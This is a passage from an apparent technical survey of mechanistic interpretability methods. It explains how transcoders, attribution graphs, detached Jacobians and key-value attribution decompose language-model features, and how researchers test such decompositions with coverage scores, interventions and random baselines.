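| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
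| Interpretable, but tied to a single token | 6 | 16 |

The difference between 41 and 38 could easily be chance. The gap is larger in the last row, which counts the interpretable features that simply detected one word regardless of context. The transcoder had far fewer of these features, which help little in tracing a computation because they only repeat the current word. The result comes from one layer of one model, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

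### De-embeddings

The fixed weights also connect features directly to words. If $W_E$ is the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings, then $W_E^\top e_k$ contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, which is how much that token's embedding would add to feature $k$. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list a de-embedding. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, the highest-scoring tokens are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers describe it as a feature for European surnames, mainly Polish ones, and they could see this without running the model on any text. ("Oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one, so the feature may be somewhat broader than Polish.)

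A de-embedding covers only the direct path from the embedding to the feature. It works well in the first layers, but deeper features depend mostly on the outputs of earlier layers. For a deeper feature, one has to trace it back to earlier features and take their de-embeddings.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how far this can go by interpreting features "blind". They allowed themselves to see activations and weights but not the text. One feature, in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, had an activation of 11.91 at token 37 of an example. The trace led back to these first-layer features, or to features connected to them:

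- At token 37, de-embeddings pointed to a semicolon.
- At token 36, they pointed to years such as 1973 and 1967.
- At token 35, they pointed to surnames, both English and Eastern European.
- At token 31, they pointed to an opening parenthesis.

The researchers guessed that the feature marks semicolons inside citations. They then looked at the text, "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which matched their guess. However, first-layer features often identify a word almost uniquely, so their activations had revealed much of the hidden text. In most of their blind studies, the researchers therefore hid those activations too.

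The method also works on a prediction that other researchers had studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 such prompts, one for each two-digit year, and picked the features in the eleventh MLP layer whose activations varied most. The strongest fixed weights into these features through one head came from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The eleventh-layer features respond to years in a certain range and raise the scores of later years.

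A small set of these transcoder features also did better than an equally small set of neurons when the researchers set everything else in the layer to zero. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance and ended this advantage, possibly because that feature raises the scores of all years about equally.

### Tracing a feature back step by step

With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, every term in the sum is a feature, a head, an embedding, a constant or an error, and we can expand features and heads further. Direct feature attribution (DFA) does this for one attention layer. Repeating it on the important inputs, then on their inputs, is known as recursive DFA. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a closely related procedure, which carries a vector backwards through the model:

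1. Start with the encoder vector $f$ of the feature to explain, at its token $t$.
2. Take the dot product of $f$ with everything earlier layers wrote at that token. This gives the contribution of each transcoder feature, each head, and the token's embedding.
3. Keep the $N$ largest contributions.
4. Compute a new vector for each one. For a transcoder feature $j$, it is $(f \cdot d_j)\, e_j$, and the trace stays at the same token. For a head that attends to token $s$, it is $a_{t,s}\, W_V^\top W_O^\top f$, and the trace moves to token $s$.
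5. Go back to step 2 with each new vector, until the trace reaches the embeddings or a set number of steps.

The new vector in step 4 measures how strongly anything earlier in the model affects the original feature along this route. Layer normalisation adds a scaling factor at each step, and the researchers freeze each factor at its recorded value. Apart from the selection in step 3, the procedure is equivalent to multiplying each input by a gradient computed with attention and normalisation frozen.

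In the invented Vancouver example, the city feature contributed 0.72 to the "English" feature. Each unit of its activation was worth 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. Suppose that the city feature comes from the transcoder of an earlier layer, and that we expand its activation of 4.0:

| Source of the city feature's activation | Amount | Contribution to "English" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Vancouver" | 3.0 | 0.54 |
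| "from", through an earlier head | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Constant | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| Total | 4.0 | 0.72 |

The original sum did not include "from", which now contributes 0.27 because it comes before "Vancouver" and helped the model recognise that word as a place. The constant also needs its own row so that the parts add up to 0.72.

The researchers merge the paths that the procedure returns into one graph, counting the first steps that several paths share only once. Step 3 keeps the graph small, but the published version selects contributions with the highest values rather than the largest magnitudes, so it drops strong negative contributions. A trace of Ge and colleagues' bracket feature could then include the opening bracket that activates the feature but omit the closing bracket that suppresses it.

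### Linear computation graphs

Ge and colleagues build the whole graph, then reduce it. They train SAEs on GPT-2's token embeddings and on the output of every attention layer, and transcoders on every MLP layer. Each active feature is a node, and each edge has a fixed weight once the attention weights are given. They call the result a linear computation graph.

The nodes with no inputs, called leaves, are embedding features, position embeddings and reconstruction errors. A person can look up the meaning of all of these except the reconstruction errors. Ge and colleagues prove that the activation of any feature in the graph equals the sum of the attributions of its leaves, where a leaf's attribution is its activation times the gradient of the target feature. This extends the identity for one attention head to all the model's layers. Their formula omits the encoder constants, which must be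 added as separate leaves for the sum to equal the feature's activation.

Ge and colleagues shorten the graph by removing the error nodes and then every node with an attribution below a threshold. Which nodes remain depends on whether this removal happens during or after the attribution calculation. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and a feature contributes 0.3 through a node that stays in the graph and 0.2 through a node that is removed. The usual order is to compute all attributions first, which gives the feature 0.5 and keeps it, though 0.2 of that depends on the removed node. Ge and colleagues remove nodes during the backward calculation, so the feature gets 0.3 and is removed too. They call this hierarchical attribution. On 20 prompts for the indirect-object task, it consistently preserved more of the model's output than the usual order did for a graph of the same size.

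The theorem lets researchers measure how much of a feature's activation a shortened graph accounts for without running the model again. Ge and colleagues add that when a researcher removes part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate and distort the measurement, which adding up leaves avoids. But because attention stays frozen, researchers can't use this sum to find out what would happen if the removed parts really were missing.

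In one of their traces, GPT-2 small has a feature that is active on the second "Web" in the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM" and promotes "M". One feature for "M" at the earlier "M" supplies 35% of that activation through the value and output matrices, and seven related features supply another 33% the same way. Most of this combined contribution passes through a single head in the sixth layer.

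To explain why that head attends to the earlier "M", the researchers expanded its attention score into feature pairs. The main pairs combine a "Web" feature at the destination with a feature at the source that marks the previous token as "Web". The researchers traced the source feature to a third-layer head that attends to the previous token, and from there to position features. The explanation alternates between what the heads copy and where they attend, and each switch between the two requires a new expansion.

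### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to extend this approach to larger models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open-source tools only handled models with up to about 2 billion.

Each graph explains one prediction, such as the next word after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active transcoder features at every layer and token, the transcoder errors, and the output scores of the most likely next words. By default, the library includes the ten most likely words, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability. For each node it explains, the library freezes the attention weights and normalisation scales and runs one backward calculation, which gives the direct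 contribution of every earlier node to that node.

The number of active features grows with the length of the text, and the table of contributions between them grows roughly with the square of that number, so the raw graph is far too dense to read. The user prunes it by choosing how much of the total influence on the output to keep. In one example, Hanna and colleagues keep 80% of the influence for nodes and 95% for edges. The user then labels the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and merges similar ones. Merging depends on judgment, so two people could easily group the same graph differently.

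The graph's error nodes hold the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoders' approximations. They keep the totals exact, but nobody can trace them further back. If much of the influence starts at error nodes, the graph may leave out the main mechanism.

Cross-layer transcoders can make the graphs shorter. An ordinary transcoder reads the input of one MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. A cross-layer transcoder feature also reads from one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The prediction for an MLP's output is then the sum of what features from all layers up to that point write there. If $d_j^{(\ell)}$ is what feature $j$ of layer $l$ writes at layer $\ell$, its direct contribution to feature $k$ in a later layer $l'$ at the same token, leaving attention aside, is

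$$z_j \sum_{\ell = l}^{l' - 1} d_j^{(\ell)} \cdot e_k$$

A property that the model passes through five MLP layers might need five similar features with ordinary transcoders but only one with a cross-layer transcoder. Hanna and colleagues confirm that cross-layer transcoders give sparser graphs but are harder to train. The difficulty is probably due in part to their size, since a 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices instead of 12.

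*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) shows why indirect paths matter. The researchers gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model's graph contains features for "accountant", which raise the score of "an" partly by activating other features that promote "a" or "an".

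To test this, they multiplied the activations of the "accountant" features and similar ones by five on prompts where a model had chosen the wrong article. This greatly improved the models' performance on prompts that need "an". When they froze all other features, leaving only the direct effect, the improvement largely disappeared, and the multiplication hurt performance as often as it helped. A sum that included only the direct inputs to the output score would therefore have missed most of what these features do.

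### Why attention paths multiply with depth

An attribution graph combines all the ways one feature can affect another into a single number, so it doesn't show which heads carried the information. Adjacent layers have only a few possible paths between them, but between distant layers the information can pass through a head in some layers and skip others. With 12 heads per layer, each layer has 13 options, counting the skip. Features in the first and last MLP layers of GPT-2 small have 11 attention layers between them, which allows $13^{11}$, or about 1.8 trillion, sequences of heads. Each sequence can also pass through many different intermediate tokens.

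The backward calculation adds up all the paths without listing them, so the total is easy to compute, but splitting it among heads is harder. Kamath and colleagues point out that cross-layer transcoders do not help with this, since they replace only the MLP layers. A search for the most important paths might work, but they leave this for future research.

Their solution is to put features at every layer, so that each edge covers a single attention layer. Any longer route then has to pass through intermediate features, where the graph records it. They tried three ways to do this:

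- They replaced the attention layers with multitoken transcoders, whose features each move through a combination of heads in one layer.
- They added SAE features for the output of each attention layer to a graph of transcoder features.
- They used SAEs on the residual stream at each layer, and computed gradients between features in adjacent layers.

Errors accumulate from layer to layer in the first two versions, and Kamath and colleagues found that error nodes came to dominate the attributions. They therefore chose residual-stream SAEs, which reduce the overall error but bring back the original MLP layers and the nonlinearity that transcoders had removed. A contribution through an MLP is now a gradient that holds for one prompt and may be hard to interpret. They accepted these less general weights so that errors would account for less of the computation.

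With these features in place, each edge between adjacent layers has three parts: what the attention layer carries, what the MLP carries, and what simply stays in the residual stream. The attention part splits by head. If feature $j$ is active at token $s$ and feature $k$ in the next layer is active at token $t$, the head loading of head $h$ is

$$L_h = a^h_{t,s}\; f_j(x_s)\; f_k(x'_t)\; d_k \cdot \big(W_O^h W_V^h\, d_j\big)$$

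where $x'_t$ is the hidden state in the next layer. A head loading records how much of an edge passed through one head. The formula uses the target's decoder vector, so the loadings do not add up to its pre-activation. Several heads in a layer can still share an edge, but long chains of heads no longer can.

Head loadings show which attention scores are worth expanding into feature pairs. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' with "grand". An earlier attribution graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large". The researchers suspected that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but the graph couldn't show whether they do.

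Kamath and colleagues used the head loadings to trace the edges to a limited group of heads. They then expanded those heads' scores and found query features for "opposite" and key features for adjectives. When they suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to predict "petit" itself and similar words such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect. Without the head loadings, they would have had to search every head in every layer for this pattern.

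### The detached Jacobian

Dictionaries cause most of the error in these graphs, so it is natural to ask how far one can get without them. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, writes a model's whole output as a sum over input tokens:

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $y$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the next word. Each $J_i$ is a matrix that depends on the whole text. A Jacobian is the matrix of all derivatives of an output with respect to an input. "Detached" means that Golden takes these derivatives with the attention weights, the normalisation scales, and one factor of each MLP's activation function treated as constants.

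This method differs from an ordinary gradient in how it treats the activation function. Many recent models use the Swish function, which multiplies a number $v$ by $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At $v = 2$, $\sigma(v)$ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we freeze $\sigma(v)$ at 0.88, the function becomes multiplication by 0.88, which reproduces the output exactly. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

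Golden applied the method to Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The method requires no training and does not change the model's output. The sum reproduced the final hidden state with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision and about one in a thousand at 16-bit precision. Relative error here is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the output. The remaining error seems to come from rounding. The method relies on layers without biases (added constants), which many open models have. GPT-2's layers have biases, so its sum would need extra terms for them.

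The result is exact but hard to read, because each embedding in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers, which gives each token a matrix with over 9 million entries. Golden uses the singular value decomposition to find the main directions in each matrix, and reports that very few matter. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which the model continues with "most", the leading output directions match words such as "most" and "one". The leading input directions match "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that have no clear connection to the text.

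If we only want to explain one output direction $u$, each token's contribution is the single number $u \cdot J_i x_i$. An SAE on the embeddings could split this number into contributions from individual features. But the contribution of "Vancouver" would combine every route through the model, with no intermediate features to explain why the word mattered.

### Key-value attribution

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also goes back to the embeddings without a dictionary, but its method, UNPACK, records the route. It treats attention heads and MLP layers as the same kind of operation, a weighted sum of values. In a head, the values come from source tokens and the weights are attention weights. In an MLP, each neuron's value is the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream, and the weight is the neuron's activation.

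The method starts with the score of a predicted word and gives each head, MLP and embedding credit for what it directly added to that score. It then works backwards, dividing each component's credit among its source tokens or neurons according to how much each contributed to the component's output. It then divides each of those shares among the earlier components that helped produce it.

For attention heads, the second stage of UNPACK gives one third of the credit to whatever produced the value, one third to whatever produced the key, and one third to whatever produced the query. The methods described so far in this section send all the credit through the values. With UNPACK, a word can therefore also receive credit for directing attention, which it would not get in a sum with frozen attention weights. The equal split is a convention that nothing in the model determines, but Chen and colleagues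 report that their results are stable when they vary such choices.

UNPACK's credits also may not add up to the original total. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to a sum of 1. Dividing one unit of credit in proportion would give them 5 and −4 units, and repeating this over many layers could produce enormous numbers. UNPACK therefore divides each contribution by at least 80% of the sum of their absolute values, here 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The inputs receive 0.69 and −0.56 units, so only about 0.14 of the original unit is passed on.

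Chen and colleagues used 100 prompts for the indirect-object task to compare their routes in GPT-2 small with three connections between heads that earlier researchers had established by intervening on the model. The expected type of head appeared in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of 3 or better and through the expected query, key or value route. This is good evidence that the routes reflect real connections in the model, at least where those connections are already known.

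But the ranking excluded heads in the first layer, and including them made some ranks worse. First-layer components received a lot of credit even on similar prompts where no name was repeated and the task did not arise. The heads known to matter mostly lost credit on those prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that first-layer components act like a constant that contributes to every prediction. Telling these components apart from the relevant heads required a matched set of prompts without the task, which researchers can't always construct.

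| | Transcoder graph | Detached Jacobian | UNPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | transcoders for every MLP layer | none | none |
| Smallest units | features and tokens | tokens | tokens, heads and neurons |
| Credit for directing attention | no | no | yes, by a fixed split |
| What the total leaves out or can't explain | transcoder errors | rounding | credit lost when terms cancel |

### Exact on one text

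An exact sum helps researchers check their work. If the contributions don't add up to the feature's value, the mismatch points to a mistake in the code or a part of the model that was left out. An exact sum also makes statements such as "this token contributed a third of the total" well defined for a given method.

As with a random dictionary, though, an exact total is not evidence of a good explanation. For any nonzero input vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $y$ but contains no information about how a model computed $y$. Golden's matrices have a tiny error, but they are informative because they come from the model's own weights.

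Two exact sums can also credit different tokens. Many MLP layers multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose the first is 2 because of "Vancouver", the second is 3 because of "speaks", and the product is 6. Freezing the first number gives all 6 units to "speaks", while freezing the second gives them to "Vancouver". Both sums are exact, and nothing in the model's computation makes one preferable, so Golden's choice of which number to freeze affects which tokens receive credit.

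The most serious limitation is that the frozen quantities apply to only one text. In the Swish example, the frozen version multiplies every input by 0.88, so if the input changed from 2 to −2, it would give −1.76, while the real function gives −0.24. Golden says that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input it was computed for, not even at nearby inputs. The old matrices therefore can't reliably predict what happens when "Montreal" replaces "Vancouver", and one has to run the model on the new text and compute new matrices.

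A transcoder weight is less precise but applies across texts. The weight between a city feature and a later feature is the same for "Vancouver" and "Montreal", so a researcher can use it to predict how the model will behave on an untested text. The prediction may still fail, because the new text can change where the heads attend, which other features are active, and how large the transcoder's error is.

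## Testing whether a decomposition is right

A weighted sum can equal the feature's value exactly and still explain very little, so no single test is enough. It makes sense to start with the simplest tests, because a coding mistake that adding up the terms would reveal can look like a discovery in a later experiment.

### Do the terms add up?

One can check a decomposition by running the model and the output SAE on a text, recording the output feature's pre-activation, and comparing it with the sum of the feature terms, the bias and the error term. The two should agree except for rounding, which caused a relative error of at most about one in a thousand in Golden's sums.

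The pattern of a larger mismatch often suggests its cause. In the invented Vancouver example, the true pre-activation is 0.835. If the terms add up to 1.035, the total is 0.2 too high because the bias of −0.2 is missing. If they add up to 0.805, the error term of 0.03 is missing. If the difference is the same on every text, a constant is probably missing. If it varies with the scale of the hidden states, the cause is more likely layer normalisation.

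The comparison must use pre-activations rather than activations. A ReLU sets the activation to zero whenever the output feature is off, so any negative total would appear to match.

### How much runs through features?

For a single output feature, a simple measure of this is the sum's coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum |\text{feature terms}|}{\sum |\text{feature terms}| + \sum |\text{error terms}|}$$

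In the Vancouver example this is 1.035 / 1.065, or 97%. The absolute values prevent large errors with opposite signs from cancelling out. Loss recovered, which Kissane and colleagues report for their attention SAEs, can't replace this measure because it averages over many texts and doesn't measure the error in one particular sum.

For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores, and *Cross-Layer TopK* gives exact definitions. Both start from the absolute values of the direct contributions, rescaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Let $\hat A_{v,u}$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes from node $u$. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of one node on another:

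$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the predicted word $t$ that starts at token embeddings rather than at error nodes:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\, \in\, \text{embeddings}} B_{t,e}$$

The completeness score is more lenient. It takes each node's coverage $f_v$, the share of its direct input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares according to each node's influence on the prediction:

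$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

Suppose the predicted word gets 60% of its input from the "English" feature, 30% directly from embeddings and 10% from an error node, and the "English" feature gets 80% of its input from embeddings and 20% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.78. For the completeness score, the predicted word has a weight of 1 and the "English" feature has a weight of 0.60, so the score is (0.90 + 0.60 × 0.80) / 1.60 = 0.86.

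*Cross-Layer TopK* reports both scores for four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts:

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, separate limit for each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
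| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The best transcoder has a completeness score of 0.90 but a replacement score of only 0.62, because small errors at each node build up along a path. If every node got 90% of its input from features and embeddings, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence along five-step paths would avoid error nodes. A graph can therefore explain most of the input to each node while more than a third of the total influence starts at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

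The error also varies by layer. With ten active features in every layer, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15–19 of 36, and below 4% in the last. Training and evaluation both left out tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of which were the first token of a text. Attention heads often attend to that token, so a dictionary trained this way could leave a large error in an attention sum.

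Neither score measures whether the features are meaningful. The replacement score tends to rise when more features are allowed to be active. JumpReLU has the second-best replacement score despite the worst reconstruction, and *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes this to JumpReLU's larger number of active features. A fair comparison therefore needs similar numbers of active features. Both scores also take the attention weights as given.

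### What the error contains

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) found that reconstruction error has a lot of structure, so we can't treat it as a random margin of uncertainty around the sum. A linear function of the original hidden state predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. As a simple illustration, an SAE that made every reconstruction 10% too short would have an error of $0.1x$, which is perfectly predictable from the hidden state $x$.

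The part of the SAE's error that a linear function can't predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, seems to be different in kind from the part it can. It contains fewer features that the SAE has not yet learned, and SAEs trained on it do worse. The researchers propose that the SAE itself may introduce some of this error. Nonlinear error still accounts for a proportional share of the rise in prediction loss when reconstructions replace the hidden states.

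A larger dictionary may not reduce the error where it is largest, because larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. If a weighted sum has a large error term on one text, the term will probably stay large after retraining with more features. Engels and colleagues tried two other ways to reduce nonlinear error. Choosing the active features with a slower, more careful method reduced it only very slightly. Using a linear transformation of the SAE outputs from earlier layers reduced it more, so it is worth checking whether an earlier layer's dictionary describes what the weighted sum leaves out.

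### Does removing a feature have the predicted effect?

Subtracting an input feature's activation times its decoder vector from a token's hidden state removes the feature and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Replacing the whole hidden state with an edited reconstruction would also remove the reconstruction error, so the result would combine the effect of removing the feature with the effect of removing the error.

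It helps to run the experiment twice, first with attention and normalisation frozen and then with nothing frozen. In the first run, removing a feature should lower the pre-activation by exactly that feature's contribution, so this run mainly tests the code. The difference between the two results measures the effects that the frozen sum leaves out. In the Vancouver example, removing the city feature leaves the output feature weakly active in the first run but switches it off in the second. Another test is whether removing the feature changes the model's prediction.

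In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used interventions to study how models choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, training SAEs on its embeddings and on the output of every attention and MLP layer. They then examined embedding features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Their prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". For each feature, they took its value from one sentence and inserted it at the same token in the other. They measured the effect on the verb with the log ratio of singular to plural probabilities, combined over 367 verb pairs. The measure gives more weight to verbs the model is likely to use and penalises changes in the overall probability of producing a verb.

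If $B_s$ and $B_p$ are the values of this measure for the singular and plural sentences, and $B_{p \to s}$ is the value for the plural sentence after the swap, the strength of the feature is

$$\text{strength}_{p \to s} = \frac{B_{p \to s} - B_p}{B_s - B_p}$$

A strength of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it made the plural sentence behave like the singular one. For example, if the value is −1 for the plural sentence, 1.5 for the singular one, and 0.25 for the plural one after the swap, the strength is 0.5.

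The table gives the results for the strongest embedding feature in each model. The first number is for giving a plural noun the singular value, and the second is for the reverse.

| Model | "The men in the park" | "The men that the dog sees" | "The man that the dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
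| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In the last column, the noun that changes is "dogs", the subject of the next verb. These are large effects for single features, and they extend to features in attention outputs. In Pythia-70M, swapping one plural feature on the subject moved a feature in the last attention layer's output at the final token 75% of the way from its plural value to its singular value.

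### Why plural and singular differ

The strongest features all mark plural nouns. In Gemma and Llama, Solinsky and Pakhomov found only one singular feature above their threshold of 0.2, and in Pythia-70M singular noun features appeared only for one set of longer sentences. They conclude that the models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. In Pythia-70M, plural nouns lead to plural verbs mostly by suppressing a feature that otherwise promotes singular verbs. A weighted sum for a singular verb might therefore contain no "singular noun" term, because the default could come from constants or from features active in both sentences.

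The two directions also differ in strength. If the sum had the same weights for both sentences, the strengths would be equal, because removing a feature and adding it back would have equal and opposite effects. But in Pythia-70M and Gemma, removing a plural feature usually has a much larger effect than adding one. For Llama's main feature, adding has the larger effect.

In Pythia-70M, eight embedding features passed the threshold on sentences like "The men that the dog sees". Their separate strengths add up to 3.6 for removal but only 0.8 for addition. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that many of their features overlap, so the same change may count several times. Overlap could explain a total above 1 but not the difference between the two totals. One possible explanation for the difference is that later layers respond fully only when several plural features occur together, which the frozen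 terms of a sum would not show. Removing any one of these features would then do a lot of damage, while adding one would have little effect.

### What interventions can miss

Running the model for every candidate feature takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use gradients to choose which ones to test, but this worked poorly in Pythia-70M, Gemma and Llama. In Pythia-70M, a gradient search on sentences like "The man in the park" found three plural features in the first MLP layer. On sentences where the subject was inside a relative clause, it found only one of them, although full-sized changes to the other two also had strong effects. In Gemma and Llama, the gradient search missed important embedding features, so Solinsky and Pakhomov had to test all 16,384 features in Gemma and all 32,768 in Llama. They suspect that gradients become too small in the early layers.

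Gradients are still useful as a first filter. Testing every embedding feature in Pythia-70M took more compute and found nothing that the gradient search had missed. The frozen gradient also gives the exact contribution of a single head. The failure affects the step from that contribution to the model's behaviour many layers later.

A feature can match the grammar without changing the verb the model predicts. Pythia-70M has more features that mark plural nouns than features that change the verb, so a researcher who looked only at which features were active would include some in the explanation that have no effect on the verb.

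An intervention can also suggest that a feature has a role it doesn't have when the model runs normally, and this mistake is harder to notice. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that one feature in the fifth MLP layer strongly promoted plural verbs when they set its value at the end of phrases like "The men that the dog sees". But when the model ran normally, the feature followed the number of the noun inside the relative clause ("dog"), not the number of "men". The intervention showed that the feature can change the verb, but not that the model uses it for this purpose. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore recommend also checking that a feature's normal values differ between sentences with singular and plural subjects.

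Interventions also need a control. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for features that explain why one head attends from the final token to the subject. They removed each of 1,024 SAE features from the head's query vector, and 11.0% of the removals cut the link between the plural noun feature and the verb feature by more than half. Removing random directions did so 11.6% of the time. The SAE's features were no better than random directions on this test, even though the SAE reconstructed the query and key vectors unusually well.

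This doesn't rule out explaining attention with features. The test covered only one head in a very small model and used an SAE trained on queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues, by contrast, steered attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku using features of the residual stream. Features of the value vectors also did much better in Pythia-70M, where a single feature carried more than half of the effect for about 54% of the important links on sentences like "The men that the dog sees".

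### Many transcoder features are neurons

An intervention can succeed even if the dictionary divides the hidden state in a largely arbitrary way. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined this problem in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one MLP neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

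Neuron features are rare in early layers. In late layers, they account for around half or more of all activations, even though they are a minority of each dictionary. Their share of late-layer activations in Gemma 3 models rises from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with a simpler substitute, which keeps only the most active neurons and applies a trained linear map to them. On Gemma 3 4B, the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output much better, but the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities are identical. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little influence on predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained directly to lower KL divergence. Without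 the map, the neurons did badly on both measures.

Three further results raise doubts about the remaining features:

- **Local behaviour.** The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the real MLP in one layer. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all other features together reached about 0.05.
- **Retraining.** In the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million features, only 22,000 did, and these supplied just 14% of activations.
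- **Starting point.** The encoder vectors of neuron features had moved far from their random initial values. Those of other features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs.

The second result matters most for weighted sums because retraining the dictionary would assign most of the activations in the sum to different features, even though the total would be the same.

There is a good case for both neurons and transcoders. A term that corresponds to a neuron refers to a real part of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of neuron features involved in arithmetic reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Transcoders, however, find things that single neurons do not. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red",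 three neurons with mixed meanings are active, while transcoder features combine two to four neurons to represent "red" more cleanly.

Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses these extra features. They did not test the Jacobian result with interventions or explain why many features in JumpReLU transcoders reappear after retraining without matching a neuron. The study concerns MLP layers, so it doesn't directly show how reliable attention features are, but its retraining test is easy to apply to any dictionary. Starting a transcoder's encoder vectors at neuron directions is a partial remedy. It raised the share of features that moderately matched a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster.

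### Random models and random dictionaries

Another way to test a dictionary is to apply the method to something it should not be able to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated it.

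In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrower in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Reconstruction did not separate random from trained models well either. Solinsky and Pakhomov found the same for Pythia-70M, where SAEs explained about as much variance before the model was trained as after.

An SAE can find features for particular words even in a random network, because the network still gives each word a consistent vector. When Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance. They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones. They stress that SAEs may still find meaningful features in trained models,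 but that the usual scores aren't enough to establish this on their own.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and made the dictionary partly random. They first created artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

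Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with restricted decoder vectors. In the mildest version, each vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and their features worked just as well for editing facts in the model.

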